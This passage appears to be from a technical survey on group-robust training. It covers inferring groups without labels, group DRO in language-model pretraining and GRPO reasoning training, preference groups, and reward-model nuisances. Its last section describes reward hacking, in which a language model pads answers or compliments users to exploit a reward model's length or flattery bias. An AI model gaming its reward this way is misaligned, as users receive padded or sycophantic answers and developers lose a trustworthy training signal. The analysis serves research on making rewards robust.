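Like RAD, XRM may mistake examples with wrong class labels for minority examples. Pezeshki and colleagues mention CrossSplit, a method for handling wrong class labels, which treats the same confident held-out mistakes as signs that a network has memorised a wrong label.

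### Two worlds with the same data

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no method can learn from inputs and class labels alone which features are invariant. They call a feature invariant if it is a direct cause of the class, so that its relation to the class stays the same in every domain. Their example has two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a binary class $Y$. The data come from two equally large domains, with no record of which domain each data point came from.

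In one possible world, $X_1$ is invariant and matches $Y$ in 75% of examples in both domains. $X_2$ is a shortcut that matches $Y$ in 80% of examples in one domain and 90% in the other, or 85% overall. In the other world, $X_2$ is invariant and matches $Y$ 85% of the time everywhere, while $X_1$ is a shortcut that matches it 80% of the time in one domain and 70% in the other, or 75% overall. In both worlds, the two features match or fail to match the class independently of each other, so the pooled data are identical:

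| | Calculation | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Both features match the class | 0.75 × 0.85 | 63.75% |
| Only $X_1$ matches | 0.75 × 0.15 | 11.25% |
| Only $X_2$ matches | 0.25 × 0.85 | 21.25% |
| Neither matches | 0.25 × 0.15 | 3.75% |

A learning method that receives only these data must treat both worlds the same way, so it relies on a shortcut in at least one of them. Domain labels would distinguish the two worlds by showing which feature's match rate changes. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that, for any distribution of inputs and classes produced by a process of this kind, another process produces the same distribution but has different invariant features.

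In Colored MNIST, the digit is the invariant feature $X_1$ and the colour is the shortcut $X_2$. Lin and colleagues also built a dataset for the opposite case, where colour is the invariant feature and the digit is the shortcut. In each test set, the shortcut matches the class only 10% of the time.

| Method | Domain labels | Test accuracy, digit is the true feature | Test accuracy, colour is the true feature |
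|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

On Colored MNIST, EIIL appears to do as well as IRM with the true domain labels. On the reversed dataset, it discards the right feature and does far worse than ERM, which works well there. The pooled training data are statistically the same in both cases, so any method that succeeds on one without extra information must fail on the other. This includes XRM, which scores 69.7% on Colored MNIST.

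Lin and colleagues conclude that EIIL, Learning from Failure and JTT work when their first model relies heavily on the shortcut. XRM's paired networks and the linear classifier that Tsirigotis and colleagues use must also rely on it for those methods to work. This is often a reasonable assumption, because networks tend to learn simple cues first and a watery background is simpler than the shape of a bird. But when the true feature is the simpler one, the first model's mistakes are mostly examples with wrong class labels or misleading appearances, and giving those examples more weight does harm.

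### What extra information is enough

Full domain labels aren't the only way out. Lin and colleagues suggest using some other variable $Z$ that comes with the data, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns how to divide the examples into environments according to $Z$. It looks for the division in which the model's features are least stable, while the model looks for features that stay stable. For this to identify the invariant features $X_v$, two conditions must hold:

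- Once $X_v$ is known, a division based on $Z$ tells us nothing more about the class, or $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$, where $\rho$ is the division and $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty.
- For every shortcut, some division based on $Z$ changes how well that shortcut predicts the class.

A variable that directly causes the class, or results from it, breaks the first condition. So does any variable that encodes the input and class together one-to-one, because it adds no outside information. EIIL in effect uses such a variable when it assigns each training example freely to an environment.

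One test of ZIN used a CelebA task where the class was whether a person is smiling and gender was the shortcut. ZIN had labels for other attributes, such as age, glasses and high cheekbones, but not for gender. With one of these attributes, its worst-case test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. Accuracy rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM using the gender labels. ZIN therefore gained much of the benefit of gender labels without anyone identifying gender as the shortcut, but it needed seven other labels for each photograph.

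The choice of $Z$ matters in practice too. In classifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the new region, ERM scored 58.3%. ZIN scored 66.1% with latitude and longitude as $Z$, but only 62.5% with climate data, which help to predict land cover and so break the first condition. EIIL scored 64.8% with no extra variable, so relying on the first model seems to have worked there.

A second dataset can play the role of $Z$. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, train a classifier whose output $\hat a$ should predict the class well in the training data but have a different relation to the class in a comparison dataset:

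$$\max\; I(y;\hat a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\,\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y\mid\hat a)\big)$$

The first term, the mutual information between the class and $\hat a$, favours any predictive feature, including the bird. The second favours features whose link with the class changes between datasets, which should rule out the bird. If 85% of the images with water show waterbirds in one dataset and 50% do in the other, both terms favour the background.

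Han and Zou say that obtaining comparison data requires no assumptions, and that one can even create it by resampling the training set unevenly. But the two datasets must contain the groups in different proportions, which is hard to check without group labels. Resampled training data also contain no information beyond the original images and classes, so by Lin and colleagues' argument, any success with them must come from an assumption about the shortcut.

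### Letting another model label the groups

A model trained on other data can also supply the missing labels. Ghosal and Li tried zero-shot labelling, which predicts the attribute without annotated examples. A model that matches pictures with text can do this when given the words "land" and "water". With such labels, probabilistic group DRO scored 89.4% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 88.7% for group DRO with human labels. Attributes as easy to recognise as these therefore need almost no human annotation.

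A person still has to choose which attribute to label. Someone decided that the background was the problem before any model labelled it. Even if a model labelled the digit and colour of every Colored MNIST image perfectly, we could not determine from those labels whether the class is supposed to mean the digit or the colour, because they only describe what is already in the images.

A language model might supply that knowledge if given the class name "waterbird", since it could infer that the lake behind the bird is irrelevant. The groups would then depend on the name and the associations the model learned for it in training. This could work well for waterbirds, but it seems less promising for a class like "high risk of readmission", where even specialists may disagree about which attributes should count.

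The labelling model can also make systematic mistakes. If it has learned from captions that ducks are usually on water, it may describe the background of a duck on grass as a pond.

Giving the labelling model a long list of attributes reduces the need to guess the right one. DISC, a 2023 method, divides the data using a "concept bank" of candidate shortcuts. A shortcut missing from the bank still goes unnoticed, and Pezeshki and colleagues warn that the patterns that mislead a network may be invisible to people. XRM can find a pattern that nobody has a word for, because it starts from the network's mistakes. But it marks images without naming the pattern, so someone still has to look through them to work out what they have in common.

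## What counts as a group when a language model is trained?

A group can mean something different at each stage of a language model's training. In pretraining, when the model learns to predict ordinary text, groups are usually topics or sources of text. Later they may be problems of similar difficulty, types of label or sets of people. Few of these groups combine a class with an attribute, as the groups in Waterbirds do, so methods that use them often guard against something other than reliance on a shortcut.

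### Topics found by a program

A language model gives every sentence $x$ a probability $p_\theta(x)$, and its loss on that sentence is $-\log p_\theta(x)$. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, so a lower perplexity is better.

Adding training text of one kind can make a language model worse at another kind. Oren and colleagues trained a model on Yelp restaurant reviews, and its perplexity on new reviews was 32. When they trained on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% news, the perplexity rose to 43. Their mixtures always contained the same 500,000 review sentences, so the added news caused the harm. A small amount of news helped slightly.

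The groups are ten topics, and nobody labelled the sentences by hand. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model, identified words that tend to occur together, and the researchers assigned each sentence to its most probable topic. They chose ten topics because this number gave stable clusters of sentences with similar meanings.

The adversary may raise a topic's weight to at most $1/\alpha$ times its share of the training data. Suppose three topics make up 20%, 70% and 10% of the data, with losses of 40, 30 and 60, and $\alpha = 0.2$. The third topic has the highest loss, so it gets its maximum weight, 0.1/0.2 = 50%. The first has the next highest loss and gets the remaining 50%, so the second gets no weight.

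Some topics are inherently harder to predict than others, so Oren and colleagues subtract an estimate of the best achievable loss on each topic. Suppose the loss is 5.0 on news and 4.0 on reviews, while the best achievable losses are 4.9 and 3.0. Plain group DRO would concentrate on news because its loss is higher, even though that loss can fall by only 0.1. Subtracting the best achievable losses leaves 0.1 for news and 1.0 for reviews, so training concentrates on reviews. Oren and colleagues estimate the best achievable loss with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. This model overestimates that loss, but the error does no harm if it is about the same for every topic, because only the differences between topics matter.

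When reviews made up 10% of the training mixture, the method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half the increase the news data had caused. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were absent from training. When the adversary could choose individual sentences instead of topics, perplexity exceeded 80. Without the correction for difficulty, training focused almost entirely on news.

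Oren and colleagues also ran the method with the true source of each sentence in place of the topics, and it did only slightly better. The lack of labels therefore made little difference, though news and restaurant reviews are unusually easy to tell apart.

### Sources of text

The source of a document is even cheaper to label than its topic, because whoever collects the text normally records where it came from. *DoReMi* (2023) uses sources as groups to decide how much of each to include in pretraining. It has three steps:

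1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture of sources.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, where a source's loss is the amount by which the second model's loss exceeds the reference model's.
3. Average the source weights from that run, and train a large model in the ordinary way on data sampled in those proportions.

The reference model serves the same purpose as the word-by-word model of Oren and colleagues. A source of random character strings would always have a high loss, so plain group DRO would focus on it for the whole run. The reference model can't predict random strings either, so the source's excess loss over the reference model is close to zero and it gains no weight.

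On the Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources, the weights found with small models made training 2.6 times as fast for a model 30 times larger. Only the sampling proportions changed in the large model's training.

The speedup does not show that the worst group is protected, because the large model trains on a fixed mixture and the speedup does not measure how it performs on its worst source. The excess loss also depends on what a small model can learn. If neither small model can learn from mathematical proofs, proofs show no excess loss and gain no weight, even though a model 30 times larger might learn a lot from them. Sources are also coarse groups. A source made up of web pages may contain both medical advice and advertising, and a higher weight on the source raises the weight of both.

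### Another meaning of "group"

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and an update makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. A popular algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Its "group" is a set of answers that the model gives to the same problem, and the algorithm has no connection with group DRO.

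Suppose the model gives $G$ answers and $k$ of them are correct. GRPO scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly each answer affects the update. In Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, the resulting update for one problem is

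$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions that would make the correct and the wrong answers more likely. With four answers, $\sigma$ is 0.5 when two are correct and 0.43 when one or three are. When all four are correct or all four are wrong, $\sigma$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

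If each answer is independently correct with probability $p$, the $G$ answers in a group are all correct or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, and the model learns nothing from that group. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, this happens in 81% of groups of four answers and 66% of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick estimate that if the model gave eight answers to each problem in Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, 44% of groups would be uninformative.

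This limits what group DRO can do here, because multiplying an update of zero by a large weight still gives zero. A mathematics problem provides no gradient until the model gets it right at least once, whereas a waterbird on land provides some until the network has fitted it.

GRPO already weights problems by difficulty, without any labels. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation $\sigma$, which makes the update proportional to $\sigma^2$. With many answers per problem, a problem with a 50% success rate would then count 5.3 times as much as one with a 5% success rate. Dividing by $\sigma$, as GRPO does, reduces that ratio to 2.3.

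### Problems grouped by the model's success rate

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) use both meanings of "group" in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They sort mathematics problems into ten groups by how often the current model solves them, then use these groups to change GRPO.

Difficulty is measured by pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct. The method keeps a moving average of pass@8 for each problem. The first group contains problems with an average below 10%, the second those from 10% to 20%, and so on. A problem changes group as the model improves, but only after its average has crossed the boundary by a set margin, which prevents chance variation from moving it back and forth. The method doesn't need difficulty labels, but someone still has to supply the correct answers.

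Pass@8 makes problems look easier than they are. The table shows what it implies if the eight answers are independent and equally likely to be correct.

| Pass@8 | Chance that a single answer is correct | Chance that four answers are all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 95% |
| 60% | 10.8% | 63% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 32% |

The last group therefore includes every problem the model solves at least a quarter of the time, even those it always solves. For a strong model, most of the training set could fall in that group, and every problem in it would get the same group weight.

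Defining groups by how often the model fails also changes what group DRO can guarantee. On Waterbirds, training can reduce the error on waterbirds on land. But the group of problems with a pass@8 below 10% will always have a pass@8 below 10%, because any problem that reaches 10% leaves the group. Progress therefore makes the group smaller instead of raising its score. Group DRO also gives no guarantee for a subject such as geometry, whose problems may be spread over all ten groups.

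In the first version, Prompt-GDRO, the model gives four answers to every problem, and each group has a weight that multiplies its updates. The weight grows exponentially with a moving average of the group's loss. The moving average reduces noise, and using the average loss per problem stops a large group from gaining weight just for its size.

This loss is GRPO's own training loss plus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, rather than the failure rate. The advantages of the four answers to any one problem add up to zero, so at the first update after the model produces them, the loss equals the penalty. A group therefore doesn't gain weight just because the model never solves it.

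That may be why most of the weight went to problems with a pass@8 between 60% and 90%, which Panaganti and colleagues call the "reasoning frontier". By the table above, the model solves these problems in about one in nine to one in four attempts. Concentrating on them makes sense because the model fails often but succeeds often enough to learn. But this is a different aim from protecting the worst group, which would be the problems the model almost never solves.

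The second version, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many answers the model gives to each problem, keeping the average at four and the weights unchanged. More answers make the update less noisy. If the variance of a single answer's contribution in group $b$ is $v_b$, then $n_b$ answers reduce it to about $v_b/n_b$, and the total noise is lowest when $n_b$ is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$.

For example, if two groups of equal size have variances of 1 and 9, the best split is two answers per problem in the first group and six in the second. The average variance is then (1/2 + 9/6)/2 = 1.0, compared with (1/4 + 9/4)/2 = 1.25 when every problem gets four. The algorithm isn't given the variances, so it learns from experience how many answers work well for each group.

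Panaganti and colleagues write that some problems received up to ten times as many answers as under a uniform allocation. But their plot shows a range of about 2 to about 12 answers per problem, and the top of that range is only about three times the four answers each problem would get under a uniform allocation.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open family of language models, on about 14,100 mathematics problems. The table gives pass@8 on their test benchmarks, which are mostly mathematics.

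| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The paper's reported gains of up to 13.13% for Prompt-GDRO and 10.64% for Rollout-GDRO are relative. In percentage points, they are 7.4 and 5.4, and Rollout-GDRO's largest gain in points is 6.0, on the 4-billion-parameter model. These gains are still substantial, and the average accuracy of a single answer also rose on every benchmark. However, the scores come from each run's peak checkpoint. If Panaganti and colleagues identified the peaks on these same benchmarks, all the scores are somewhat too high, and a method whose results fluctuate more would have its scores inflated more.

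Almost all of this evidence concerns overall performance. The only test of worst-group accuracy is a small study on the MATH benchmark. Single-answer accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a group DRO method based on classes of problem, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. About 24 groups carried weight in the Prompt-GDRO run, so the groups in that study can't have been the ten difficulty groups.

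### Groups taken from the labels

When the task is to extract information from text, the labels can also serve as the groups. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained models to annotate messages between patients and clinicians. For each relevant phrase, the model outputs one of nine codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision, then one of 38 more specific sub-codes, and then the phrase itself.

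These labels took a lot of work to produce. A research team first annotated 100 messages together to agree on the definitions. Two trained annotators then independently labelled 650 messages, and senior researchers settled the disagreements. Agreement between the two annotators averaged 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the task needed this work anyway, so the groups required no extra labelling.

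The groups therefore contain no information beyond the class. They can help with a rare or difficult code, but can't separate examples where a shortcut works from those where it fails.

STaR-DRO makes several changes to group DRO. It smooths each group's loss over time, because a small batch may contain no examples of a rare code. It can set the weight of an easy group to exactly zero in the adversary's distribution, whereas the standard algorithm always leaves some weight on every group. Finally, it converts the adversary's weights into multipliers for the training loss. With $m$ groups, a group with adversarial weight $q_g$ gets the multiplier

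$$1 + (U-1)\left(\frac{m\,q_g - 1}{m-1}\right)^{\gamma}$$

if $q_g$ is above $1/m$, and 1 otherwise. With nine groups, $U = 15$ and $\gamma = 0.75$, a group with 40% of the adversarial weight has a multiplier of about 7.

Fodeh and colleagues say that this avoids reducing the weight of easier groups. The multipliers don't reduce it, but dividing the training loss by their sum does. In a batch of three examples with multipliers of 7, 1 and 1, each of the easier examples has a ninth of the total weight instead of a third. The limit $U$ bounds this effect but doesn't remove it.

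They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and standard group DRO on four sizes of Llama, another open family of language models. The table gives the F1 score for the codes. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
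| 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

Standard group DRO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all but the largest model. STaR-DRO gained just over one point on the two middle sizes and just over two on the largest. The paper claims an improvement in code F1 on all four models, but the score fell by 0.08 on the smallest.

Group DRO usually gives up some average performance to improve the worst group, so overall F1 isn't the most relevant test. For individual codes, Fodeh and colleagues mainly report validation loss. On the 3-billion-parameter model, group DRO and STaR-DRO both reduced the average loss on rare codes to 0.286, from 0.313 with ordinary fine-tuning. STaR-DRO's advantage was on frequent codes, where the loss was 0.358 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.332 with group DRO and 0.309 with STaR-DRO. Frequent codes had a higher loss than rare ones even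 with ordinary fine-tuning, so the rarest group needn't be the hardest.

This loss covers the brackets and quotation marks in the model's output as well as the labels, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model assigns more labels correctly.

### Coarse or fine groups

Fodeh and colleagues tried five ways of defining the groups on the 3-billion model.

| Groups | Code F1 | Sub-code F1 |
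|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 78.9 | 64.9 |
| Code | 80.0 | 66.0 |
| Sub-code | 79.1 | 66.1 |
| Number of annotations | 79.2 | 65.5 |
| Code and sub-code | 79.2 | 65.4 |
| Code, sub-code and number of annotations | 78.8 | 65.4 |

They conclude that the method is robust to the choice of groups, because the scores are close together. But the method improves on ordinary fine-tuning by only about a point, and on code F1 that gain disappears with the finest grouping. The finest groups must have been very small. The training set has 1,268 sentences, and in the annotated data the rarest sub-code, for encouraging questions, occurs only twice.

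One message can contain several annotations and so belong to several groups. In the runs above, each annotation's multiplier applied only to the part of the output that expresses it. When Fodeh and colleagues instead gave the whole example the average of its multipliers, grouping by code scored 78.9, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. A single weight can't give a hard annotation more influence on training than an easy one in the same example.

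Regularisation matters here, as it did for image networks. Increasing the penalty on large parameters from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the validation loss for all nine codes. The gap between the best and worst codes narrowed from about 0.12 to 0.08, a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as roughly twofold.

### People who disagree

Developers also train language models on human preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they chose. The groups can then be sets of annotators, defined by country or age, for example.

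Annotators can disagree about which of a language model's answers is better, whereas in Waterbirds everyone agrees which birds are waterbirds. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a short answer to some question and 20% prefer a long one. If the model assigns probability $p$ to "short is better", the loss is $-\ln p$ for the majority and $-\ln(1-p)$ for the minority.

| Training | $p$ | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
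|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Group DRO | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Group DRO equalises the losses by training the model to favour neither group's preference. It can't satisfy both groups because no single prediction is right for both. The algorithm can't settle whether this is fairer than following the majority, because that is a question about values. If the model were given each user's group, it could give each group what it prefers, but developers would then need group labels during use as well as training.

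Ramesh and colleagues apply the worst-group objective to preferences in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024). They assume the developer knows which group each comparison came from, and give more weight to groups with higher losses. Confusingly, their method is also abbreviated to GRPO.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) does not use predefined group labels. It sorts people into clusters with similar preferences and learns a reward model for each cluster. Each reward model is a network that scores answers by how much people in that cluster would like them. The language model is then trained to raise the score for whichever cluster is worst off. The clusters needn't match any demographic group, so this method can find a disagreement that nobody thought to record, but it may miss a small group whose preferences differ from the majority's on only a few questions.

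Finding the worst-off cluster also requires comparing scores between clusters. A person's choices show which of two answers they prefer and, over many choices, how reliably they prefer it. But adding 10 to all of one cluster's scores would fit those choices equally well. A convention therefore has to set the zero point for each cluster, and it can determine which cluster counts as worst off.

### Removing a nuisance from a reward model

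A reward model can learn shortcuts of its own. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, it may reward length itself, and the language model can then raise its score by padding its answers. Length is the nuisance variable, and a program can label each answer's length by counting words.

*ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs that share the same features. One output is trained to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and only the second serves as the reward. The paper reports that this almost eliminates the reward's correlation with length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) aims more generally for a reward that stays the same when an irrelevant property of the answer changes. It considers length, flattery and discrimination, among other nuisances.

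Zero correlation between score and length is a weak requirement. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length, giving 0 to answers of 100 words, 1 to those of 200 and 0 to those of 300. If the three lengths are equally common, the correlation is zero. A language model could still get the highest score every time by writing 200 words of nonsense.

Removing length can also do damage, because part of the correlation between length and preference reflects real quality. For example, a proof with all its steps is longer than one with a gap. Removing the background damages a bird classifier trained on skewed data for the same reason.

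A model can still exploit a nuisance feature that nobody has identified, unless that feature happens to vary with an identified one. For example, a reward might add 1 point for every 100 extra words and 1 point for every compliment to the user. If a developer removes the effect of length, each compliment still earns a point, and the model can replace a sentence of padding with praise of the same length. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning than for a fixed classifier because training searches for high-scoring answers, so a flaw that affected few of the annotators' original comparisons can end up affecting most of the model's answers.
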